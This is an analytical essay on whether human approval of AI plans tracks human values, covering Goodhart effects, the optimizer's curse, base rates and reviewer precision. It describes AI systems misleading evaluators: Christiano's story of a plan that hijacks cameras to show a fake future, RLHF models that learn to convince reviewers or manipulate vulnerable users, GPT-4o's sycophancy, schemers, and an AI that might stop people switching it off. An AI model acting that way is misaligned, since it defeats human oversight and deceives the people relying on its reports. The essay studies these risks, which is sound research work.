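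David Lewis stayed closer to ordinary people in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). According to Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away doesn't value smoking. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning that we had imagined as fully as possible what it would be like. "We" are people with dispositions like ours, and creatures of another kind might have other values.

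Suppose some view like this is right. Let A* be the set of plans that people would approve if they knew each plan's real outcome and could vividly imagine living with it. Then A* = G by definition, so ideal approval is both necessary and sufficient for a plan to preserve human values. But A, the set that today's panel approves, differs from A*. Actual approval is only evidence of ideal approval, just as a first impression of a house is only evidence of whether someone will like living there.

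Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes what a person decides from what he calls their volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity. A powerful AI system would start from "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

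Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once. He would need years of education and argument to accept other conclusions, and he would find some incomprehensible. This scale is also a rough guide to how much actual approval is worth. Fred's verdict on the boxes is excellent evidence once he has looked inside them. His verdict on the design of an AI system is much poorer evidence, because in a later part of the story he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He could still rule out some disasters, such as an AI system filling the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

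CEV could in principle endorse plans that nobody alive can understand, but Yudkowsky is wary of acting on them. If there were an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, he thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify filling people's lives with them. An objection we can't understand should count for much more than an endorsement we can't understand. This caution means giving up some good plans, as a cautious human panel also does.

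Idealising people also changes them, which can distort a measurement of their values. Robert Shope called this the conditional fallacy in 1978. The mistake is to explain a thing by what would happen under some condition when bringing about that condition would change the thing. Suppose people value finding things out for themselves, and a plan would have an AI system answer every open question by next week. Fully informed reviewers have nothing left to find out, so they may not see what anyone would lose.

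Peter Railton suggested fixing this problem by asking what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith illustrated the difference with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit the winner with the racket. A calm, fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, there will be a fight, so the rational version would advise leaving the court. Fully informed reviewers could likewise see that discovery still matters to people who don't know the answers.

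This works well for the squash player, whose calm self is only an hour or so away, but it becomes less convincing as the distance grows. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who fully understood every life a person might lead could be too different from that person to speak for them. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise the future Freds, who would disagree with one another about which AI system to build because their lives had gone differently.

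Another problem is that the ideal panel will never meet, so some procedure has to estimate its verdict. Yudkowsky warns that labelling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, and imagines one that replaces a person named Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Real mistakes would be harder to spot. People would have to study the procedure and decide whether it extrapolates properly, so the plan to run it could also look good to them and fail.

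### Looking for what produces values

Wentworth's talk suggests checking a plan against whatever generates human values. The values themselves may be too complicated to write down, but their source may be simple enough to provide a standard that is both right and checkable.

The argument starts from the size of the human genome, which has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Any part of human values that people don't learn from their surroundings must fit into that space, along with the instructions for building the rest of the body. One listener summed up Wentworth's estimate as tens or hundreds of components, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

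The same listener asked how this fits with the common view in alignment that human values are complex. Wentworth accepts that view but distinguishes the values from their generators, which turn a great deal of experience into values. If researchers found the generators, they could give an AI system the kind of data people grow up with, and the system should be able to reconstruct human values to within the ordinary differences between people.

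Another listener objected that many of our values are cultural, and that a human raised without culture might not be intelligent in the usual way. Wentworth found this plausible but thought it changed little, because culture reaches a child through the environment and so is part of the data. Data from a particular culture should produce values typical of that culture.

With this reply, the argument about size still holds, but someone has to choose the data. Stone Age people had much the same genes as we do but, as another listener pointed out, different values. If researchers fed the generators data from a medieval childhood, they would presumably get medieval values. Researchers can't determine from the generators which of these values a plan ought to preserve.

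The commenter who compared plans with sorting programs liked the idea but wouldn't bet their life on it. They worried that researchers might find what they *think* are the generators, train AI systems with them, and get plans that merely look good. But they also thought the true generators might be simple enough for people to check, and since these would be equivalent to human values, people should be able to make sense of them on reflection.

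A small set of generators would be easier to check than a full list of human values. Researchers could also test the set by feeding in records of real childhoods and comparing the results with the adults those children became. But small things aren't always readable, as the Brainfuck sorting program shows, and biologists have had the human genome for more than two decades without being able to read anyone's values from it. The tests would also cover only the kinds of lives people have already led, and a plan from a powerful AI system might create very different ones.

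People can understand a generator completely and still be unable to judge its products easily. The Mandelbrot set comes from a one-line rule: start at zero, then repeatedly square the number and add a constant c. The constant belongs to the set if the results stay bounded. If they grow without limit, a finite calculation is enough to detect it. But for some values of c, someone could repeat the step for years and still not know whether that growth was about to begin. Similarly, reviewers might understand where human values come from and still be unable to say whether a particular outcome preserves them.

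### Values about things that nobody sees

Suppose the search succeeds, and researchers have a correct function that scores how good any state of the world is. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what this function's inputs are. In Wentworth's model, a person chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility u that depends on variables X in the person's picture of the world. Most of these variables are latent, so the person can only estimate them, but the person cares about what those variables really are.

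An AI system might show someone pictures of possible futures and ask for a ranking. In one future, a genocide is taking place in a country the person knows little about, but none of the pictures show it, so it doesn't lower that future's ranking. In other futures, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those futures low. The AI system may then learn to prefer futures in which mass killings stay out of the news. A description of a plan can mislead in the same way if every line is accurate but it leaves out what matters most.

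Asking people to rank actions instead of outcomes doesn't solve this. Wentworth notes that it would work for people who had unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world that could represent everything the AI system might do. A premodern villager asked to approve a genetic engineering programme would have none of these.

The AI system could use its own, better model of the world, but some things that people value may be missing from it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would satisfy this wish. Perhaps a family's honour is a little like this.

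Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, replied that nobody should impose a translation between the two models from outside. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to adjust, so he argued that an AI system should learn which adjustments they endorse. Demski added that beliefs matter as well as values, because people have good reason to distrust the plans of an AI system that has their values exactly right but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. This leads back to approval on reflection, but with people's beliefs idealised as well as their wishes.

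### Whether people can care about what they cannot comprehend

On a more optimistic view, if people care only about things they can understand, then perhaps the parts of a plan they can't understand can't matter to them, and their approval is more reliable than it seems.

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025) argues that something too hard for people to comprehend or influence can't have become one of their values, because they could never have pursued it. New values grow out of older and simpler ones. For example, people care about diamonds, but not about quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and those of other objects. A caveman comprehends his spear in this sense if he knows how it normally behaves, even if he knows no science.

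Several readers disagreed. One said that part of the appeal of friendship is that the other person can always surprise you. Another pointed out that people pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding its chemistry. Q Home answered that people care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things, such as the fact that some foods taste better than others. That probably covers both examples, but it makes "comprehend" mean little more than "recognise". Q Home's answer also has to account for de Font-Reaulx's (2025) point, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, that people can value things they have never thought about, because what counts is how they would judge those things if they encountered them.

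Even if the premise is true, approval isn't enough to show that a plan preserves human values. The premise limits which features of an outcome can matter to people, but reviewers still have to work out whether a plan would produce an outcome with those features. Q Home imagines a patient who doesn't understand the human body but does understand a doctor who says that something incomprehensible could kill them, or that some incomprehensible change is necessary to keep them alive. The patient can follow everything that matters to them, but can't tell whether the doctor is right. Likewise, people can easily comprehend a genocide, but the person in Wentworth's example ranked a future with a genocide highly because the pictures left it out.

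Q Home hopes to deal with this by ordering all variables by how easy they are to comprehend or influence, then automatically translating an AI system's complicated model into simpler terms. The ordering would also rule out strange methods, so an AI system could turn cars pink with paint but not by arranging water droplets in the air to create an illusion. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that people and AI systems may not share a single scale of complexity. Paint seems simple to us because factories already make it. For an AI system starting from nothing, manipulating the people looking at the cars might be easier.

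Q Home describes the proposals as conceptually simple rather than practical. If the translation worked, reviewers could judge a plan by a trustworthy account of what it would do to the things they care about. They would still need a reason to believe the translation was correct, other than the account looking right.

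## How many of the plans people approve are good

Reviewers who have neither a specification nor a trustworthy translation may still be right most of the time. Two numbers describe how well they do. Precision is the share of approved plans that are good, and recall is the share of good plans that the reviewers approve:

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

The approval test is sufficient if precision is 100%, and necessary if recall is 100%. If a pool holds 90 good plans and a panel approves 10 plans, 9 of them good, the panel's precision is 90% and its recall is 10%.

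### Counting the proposals that look promising

In 2022, a LessWrong discussion about using AI systems to do alignment research raised the question of how low precision might be. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers don't have to solve alignment once and for all, because they could build an AI system that helps them find better techniques. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, uses Leike's term "minimal viable product" for a system that does this work at least as well as the top human experts. Such a system could speed up the research, since human experts are slow and scarce. But people would have to decide which of its proposals to adopt, which is an approval test.

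Wentworth objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also favours proposals that fool the reviewer. Another reader put numbers on the worry:

- There are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits, each about 200 words long if read as text.
- Perhaps 2^1,000 of them are coherent English.
- Of these, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer.
- Of the promising ones, 2^100 are correct and would lead to an aligned AI.

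A promising proposal picked at random is then correct with probability 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100, or about 8 in 10^31. Requiring a proposal to look promising narrows the search by 9,800 bits. The last 100 bits have to come from something other than appearance, since all the remaining proposals already look promising.

The reader made these numbers up. The figure for English is about right, because 10,000 bits hold 1,250 characters and Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter. Nobody has a comparable estimate for the other two, and the argument depends on the gap between them. The count also leaves out correct proposals that don't look promising, so it doesn't measure false rejections.

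Someone asked whether all 2^200 proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher, or would only look good at a glance. The reply used more invented numbers. Perhaps 2^300 proposals would pass the quick checks used in training, 2^200 would survive a month of expert thought, and 2^150 would survive five years. Even after five years, a random survivor would have only about a 1 in 10^15 chance of being correct. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, expected scrutiny to work much better than this. He agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but thought the opposite would quickly become true in a long evaluation with well-informed critics.

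Wentworth gave a version of the argument without numbers, using the set of all possible ten-page documents. Being good is a complicated extra requirement on top of looking good, and in a space with so many dimensions, each complicated requirement shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. Wentworth concluded that only a tiny fraction of the documents that look good are good.

Christiano objected that this argument applies just as well to people. If it were reliable, almost everything human researchers wrote while trying to do good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, which Christiano thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The argument's conclusion is also the same however clever the reviewer is, which suggested to Christiano that it leaves out what matters. Christiano thought people would make better estimates by imagining delegating the work to sociopathic humans,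 who are capable but don't share their employer's aims.

Wentworth replied that people who write their own proposals can see how they arrived at them, so they can trust the process as well as the output. This supplies many of the missing bits of information. Someone who explains their thinking well can pass part of this benefit on to others. Wentworth doubted that the benefit would carry over to AI systems, because an AI's reasoning may be so unlike ours that it could more easily fake a human-looking train of thought than follow one.

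An honest process helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that an approved plan is good. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that he sincerely believed, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Honesty does prevent a more dangerous kind of error. As another reader of Leike's post put it, human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking secure while being insecure.

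This exchange shows what is wrong with the count. It gives the precision for a machine that picks promising proposals at random, and no real source of plans does that. If q(p) is the probability that a source produces plan p, then

precision = (sum of q(p) over A ∩ G) / (sum of q(p) over A).

Precision is the probability that an approved plan is good. It equals the number of good plans people would approve divided by the number of all plans they would approve only if each of those plans is equally likely to be proposed. A source that mostly proposes good plans can have high precision even if the bad plans people would approve outnumber the good ones by 2^100 to one.

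Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar criticism of a related argument about schemers, which are AI systems that deceive people while pursuing hidden goals. According to that argument, AI systems are likely to become schemers because schemers can have almost any goal, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Belrose and Pope point out that similar counting would show that neural networks can't learn. Among all the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks often succeed.

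That is a good reason to ignore the figure of 2^−100, but not to expect high precision, because the training that makes networks succeed on new data also pushes them towards whatever the developers reward. If developers reward approval, the system will learn to produce plans from A, and something other than that reward has to make those plans good.

### The same reviewers with different plans

The source matters even when the reviewers' judgement stays exactly the same. Let b be the share of good plans in the pool, which statisticians call the base rate. Let r be the reviewers' recall and f the share of bad plans that they approve. Bayes' rule gives

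precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a panel approves 80% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would approve the following:

| Share of the pool that is good | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Because the panel is the same in every row, its approval always multiplies the odds that a plan is good by r/f = 0.80/0.05 = 16, which is four bits of information. That is plenty to make a plan probably good if the odds started even, but far too little if they started at 999 to one against.

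This helps answer Rob Miles's question of how people ever accomplish anything. People get many tries, and the plans they review come from authors who have trained for years, copy what worked before, and mostly want the plan to succeed. In the thread's invented numbers, a random string is a correct proposal with probability 2^−9,900, so an author whose proposals are right half the time has supplied about 9,900 bits of selection before anyone reviews them. The panel's review adds four more bits.

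A good record at approving human plans is therefore weaker evidence of the reviewers' skill than it seems. Suppose the city has a panel, and 94% of the plans it approved from experienced nurses turned out well. If the panel starts reviewing plans from a source that gets only one in a hundred right, 14% of the plans it approves will turn out well, even though its members are as careful as ever. The drop in their approval rate, from 43% to about 6%, would at least warn them. But if the new source is good at making bad plans look good, f (the share of bad plans approved) rises, which raises the approval rate and removes the warning. Once f reaches r (the share of good plans approved), approval gives no information about whether a plan is good.

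Asking more panels could help. If three panels like this one judged independently and all had to approve, the odds that an approved plan from the pool with 1% good plans was good would be 16^3 / 99, or about 41 to one. Precision would rise to 98%, although recall would fall to 51%. But panels that have read the same textbooks will tend to overlook the same faults. In the extreme case where all three make identical mistakes, precision stays at 14%.

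Leike argued in the thread that precision matters much more than recall, because computing power can make up for low recall. If a panel rejects most good plans, the AI system can generate more. The panel has to review 1/(br) plans on average to approve one good one. If one plan in a hundred is good and recall is 80%, that is 125 plans. A much stricter panel might approve only 0.8% of good plans and one in 100,000 bad plans. Its precision would be 89%, but it would have to review 12,500 plans for each good one it approved.

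Leike is right that this is often a good trade, but computing power only generates the plans, and people still have to review them. If each review takes a working day, 12,500 of them would occupy one person for about 50 years. Greater strictness also improves precision only if it reduces the approval rate for bad plans by a larger proportion than the rate for good ones. If the panel halves both r and f, precision stays the same and the number of reviews needed per approved plan doubles. Generating more plans doesn't help if recall is zero for the kind of plan people need, as it would be if every plan that solved the problem were incomprehensible and the panel rejected such plans.

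In a comment, Leike described the strong claim that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If this were true, training on human feedback should in principle be enough to align the research system. Leike thought the claim was probably false, and put more hope in people evaluating proposals with help from AI systems.

### Searching for the highest-rated plan

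A low base rate of good plans can leave many bad plans among those that reviewers approve. Selection for approval, which means searching through many plans or training a system to find the ones people rate highest, can make this worse by favoring plans that reviewers mistakenly rate highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

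Whether the law applies depends on what the mistakes are like. Let v(p) be a plan's true value and a(p) the rating that reviewers give it, on the same scale. Suppose that the rating is never wrong by more than ε. If p₁ is the top-rated plan and p₂ the truly best one, then

v(p₁) ≥ a(p₁) − ε ≥ a(p₂) − ε ≥ v(p₂) − 2ε.

If every plan's rating is within ε of its true value, the top-rated plan is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, however many plans there are. With ratings out of 100 and errors of at most five points, the gap is at most ten points. But this error limit has to hold for every plan in the pool, including strange ones unlike any that reviewers have judged before, and a search for high ratings will find the exceptions.

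It is more realistic to assume that most mistakes are small and larger ones are increasingly rare. Suppose a = v + e, where the value v and the error e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages about 3.24. Ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the top rating averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. On average, value and error contribute equally to a high rating, so the winning plan's value averages about half that, or 2.3.

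The reviewers expected 4.6, so they will be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Choosing by rating was still a good idea, since a random plan is worth 0 on average and even reviewers who knew the true values would have got only 3.2.

A plan can be better than a random one and still fail to preserve human values. Suppose a plan must have a value of at least 3 to preserve them. About one random plan in 740 meets this standard, compared with roughly one in six of the winners from searches through 1,000 plans. Selection makes success more than a hundred times as likely, but most of the winners are still false approvals.

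Reviewers might also make a rare but extreme mistake. Suppose one plan in 500 produces such a convincing illusion of success that reviewers rate it 10, whatever it is really worth. These plans are no better or worse than the others on average.

| Plans searched | Average top rating, ordinary errors only | Average value of the winner, ordinary errors only | Average value of the winner, with illusions |
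|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search through ten plans hardly ever includes an illusion. A search through 1,000 includes at least one about 86% of the time, and when it does, the reviewers always choose an illusion. They would get the best results by searching slightly fewer than 100 plans. If they search 10,000, they give the chosen plan a rating of 10, but it is on average no better than one picked at random.

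Something similar happens whenever errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x shrinks like 1/x^k when x is large, while values still follow a bell curve. Plans with a very high rating t then have an average value of only about (k + 1)/t. With k = 3, plans rated 10 have an average value of about 0.4, and plans rated 100 about 0.04. Beyond some point, the average value falls as the rating rises, because a huge error is a likelier explanation for such a rating than a huge value.

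Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this problem for RLHF in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from its behaviour before RLHF, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. The paper proves that this penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, because some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. It also reports measurements of some open reward models, the programs that predict human ratings during training, whose errors were consistent with light tails. That is reassuring about those programs, but we can't infer from it what errors people will make about plans from much more capable systems.

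### Videos of a future that looks good

Christiano has described how one of those extreme errors could arise. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), an AI system sees the world through cameras and learns to predict what they would show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them. The system learns to predict these ratings too, then searches for plans whose videos people would like. It is a natural way to build an approval test, and the reviewers even get to see an outcome instead of a list of steps. In Christiano's story it goes wrong as follows:

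1. The system's model of the world is better than the reviewers' own understanding.
2. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that are obvious in the model but invisible to people. For instance, a plan might change a few configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that actually enlists an outside attacker.
3. With this influence, the plan can take control of the cameras and show a fiction.
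4. The fiction can look much better than any future that is actually possible, so the search picks the plan that produces it.

The predicted video in this story shows with perfect accuracy what the cameras would record. Improving the predictions therefore wouldn't help, and might make things worse, because the system needs an accurate model to find plans that fool the cameras. It can find such a plan without any wish to deceive people, as long as it searches widely enough among plans that include some deceptive ones.

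The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Real futures have to obey the laws of nature and share limited resources, while a fake video only has to look good. If the best fake looks better than the best real future, a thorough enough search will always end with a fake.

Christiano thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and says it might take a long time. He uses the story to test a training method, not to forecast what will happen. He proposes a way of training AI systems, looks for any plausible story in which it fails badly, and drops or repairs the proposal if he finds one. By that standard, a single story is enough to reject plain human feedback. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular approval test also needs to know how likely the story is, which depends on how capable the system is, how widely it searches, and how hard the cameras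 are to tamper with.

### What the reviewers leave out

A plan can also score well and do harm even if nothing is faked, by taking resources away from things the reviewers don't see. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and the philosopher Sven Neth has since criticised and repaired their argument.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as how happy people are and how much beauty there is. Each has a lowest possible level, and because resources are limited, people can't raise all of them for ever. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy that someone maximises depends on only some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest level. If one of those features were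 still above its lowest level, someone could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, and resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature below 0. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises only happiness ends up at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If both features started at 3, the total has fallen from 6, but if both started at 2, it has risen slightly from 4, even though all the beauty is gone.

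Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't by itself show that maximising a proxy does harm, because the gain might be worth the loss of the other features. They tried to close this gap with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the states within the resource limit that have at least that much value form a closed and bounded set. These include states where features fall below their lowest levels. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough, which may not be possible in reality. Neth also objects that the condition rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can do harm in those cases too.

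Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to check against experience. It requires that some neglected feature is currently above its lowest level, and that every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present. If this holds, pushing the proxy to its maximum must eventually make the world worse than it is now. In the example, it holds when both features start at 3, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when they start at 2.

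Neth calculates that the best state has a value of 6.64, while the state that maximises the proxy has a value of 4.25. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as the difference, about 2.4, to find out the true value and maximise that instead. Compared with the present state of 3 and 3, maximising the proxy loses 1.75.

The care of elderly residents could easily meet Neth's condition. Suppose the city's reviewers can see waiting times, falls and the cost of medicines, but not how lonely people are. Nurses who stop to chat have less time for everything else. A modest search for better plans might find one that cuts waste and leaves the chatting alone, but a very thorough search would find one that ends the chatting. Every number the reviewers look at would improve, but many residents would probably be worse off.

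Neth's argument is about what happens when optimisation is taken as far as possible, and Neth is clear that it doesn't show how soon things go wrong. Choosing the best of ten plans by experienced nurses is far from that extreme. Reviewers, unlike a fixed formula, can also change what they look at. If someone's mother complains that nobody talks to her any more, the panel can start asking about loneliness. But the panel can only respond this way to problems that somebody notices and reports to it.

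### How much selection is too much

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton looked for the point at which more selection might stop helping and start doing harm. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model's scores instead and called these the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, selected text that the smaller models rated highly, and then scored that text with the large model.

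They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of a statistical distance between the selected text and what the system would have written anyway. Taking the best of n samples gives d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 has a d of about 2.4. For this kind of selection, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at d = α/β. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models generally did better.

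The curves were smooth, but the researchers could predict them only because they had a gold standard to compare against. No such standard exists for human values. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can therefore predict the point past which better scores may go with worse results. They think passing this point is plausibly the normal outcome of strong optimisation, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

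Even if human approval were a perfect measure of value, a system trained on it would only approximately seek approval, because training data is finite, computing power is limited, and no network can represent every function. In situations unlike its training, the system might do something else entirely. People often overlook this and assume that a trained system maximises what its developers rewarded.

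Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point is hard to find, but that doesn't show that it is close. If people set a limit without knowing where the breaking point is, they could set it too late, or give up a great deal of benefit for nothing. Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger for plans that people can't undo, because people may be able to find the breaking point of a reversible plan by going slightly past it.

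### What happened when developers trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people's mistakes worse. They had language models answer questions about long passages and write programs, both before and after RLHF. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers compared these judgements with the right answers.

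After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted, which is f in Bayes' rule, rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. If f rose from 5% to 29% for the imaginary panel above, its precision on a pool where half the plans are good would fall from 94% to 73%.

Researchers who later examined the study's code reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claim. The models were also small and are now several generations old, and the reviewers had only a few minutes. The safest reading is that the study shows what can happen when a reward is easy to exploit, not what RLHF normally does.

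Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found a subtler effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A panel checking a random sample of conversations would mostly see the good behaviour. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some cases and backfired in others. Because the users were simulated, we can't infer from the 2% figure how common this would be among real people.

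The clearest case outside a laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had passed its tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

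OpenAI's mistake was easy to correct because the company could see the harm and restore the old version. Neth discusses a similar general rule, under which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. The rule requires less information than measuring true value, since people only have to know whether that value is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to know, because the harm may come years later or a decline may have an unrelated cause. A capable AI system might also prevent people from switching it off.

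People can also select less for approval. One reader of Leike's post suggested training AI systems to imitate existing human alignment research instead of rewarding them for proposals that reviewers like. A good imitator would make roughly the same mistakes as human researchers, at roughly the same rate, so the reviewers' experience with human proposals would still be a fair guide. It could greatly speed up research by producing more of it. But it would mostly produce the kind of proposal that people can already write, and developers who want something better will be tempted to start choosing the proposals that look best.

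## Whether a plan is easier to check than to produce

Anyone who wants better plans than people can write has to judge plans that people could not have written. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody can do this for the plans that matter most. *AGI Ruin* is a list of 43 points, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, in which he explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking.

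The plans in question are for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a step large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His usual example is burning every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. Points 28 to 30 of the list then run roughly as follows:

1. A powerful AI system searches among options that people would never consider, so they can't foresee everything it might do.
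2. Its outputs have to pass through the real world, which nobody fully understands, before they have the consequences that people care about. People therefore can't tell from an output whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must use something that the AI system knows and they don't. At the very least, it knows that these actions lead to the result they want.
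4. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything that the actions would do.
5. So no plan is both powerful enough to be a pivotal act and simple enough for people to make it safe by checking it first.

Step 3 is hard to deny, and most of the dispute is about step 4. A chess player can fail to find a forced checkmate in five moves and still follow it easily when someone plays it out on the board. For step 4 to hold, the plan must depend on knowledge that reviewers can't learn during the review, or have effects they wouldn't think to look for.

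Yudkowsky adds that people couldn't be sure of seeing through a plan even from a hostile human no cleverer than themselves. A dishonest accountant, for example, can fool an equally clever auditor. Plans are therefore hard to check both because the planner knows more than the reviewers and because the planner may be trying to deceive them.

The list's preamble suggests that deception matters a great deal. In it, Yudkowsky says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. They would be carrying out a plan they could not have devised. Unlike people reviewing an AI system's plan, though, they could trust the author.

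*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) contains anonymous comments on each point from eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Point 28 was among those they agreed with most. One member strongly agreed with point 29, because in many areas consequences are hard to observe or to trace to their causes. Another mostly agreed but thought that people might be able to evaluate the AI system's reasoning instead. Point 30 divided the team. One member rejected it because checking a solution ("verification") is easier than producing one ("generation"), and another because of the idea of a pivotal act. Someone who expects many modest steps to make the world safe can still find the approval test useful, even if they accept that nobody could check a pivotal act.

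### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem later in the same list. People in the thirteenth century who were shown the correct design of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. The machine pumps a fluid around a loop, compressing it so that it gets hot enough to give off heat outdoors, then letting it expand so that it gets cold enough to absorb heat indoors.

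The Arbital encyclopaedia entry *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. The chess computer Deep Blue is an example, since anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows facts that people don't, and can use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Deep Blue was not strongly uncontainable, because it won by rules that its opponents knew.

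The same agent can be containable in one area but not in another. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But Arbital notes that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world. A computer that found a way onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

There are two main arguments for expecting powerful AI systems to be strongly uncontainable. The first is that some areas, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood. Optical illusions and hypnosis were surprising discoveries, and nobody knows how many more there are to come. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have recognised many of the twentieth century's solutions, although their brains were much like ours. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know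 all the laws that matter.

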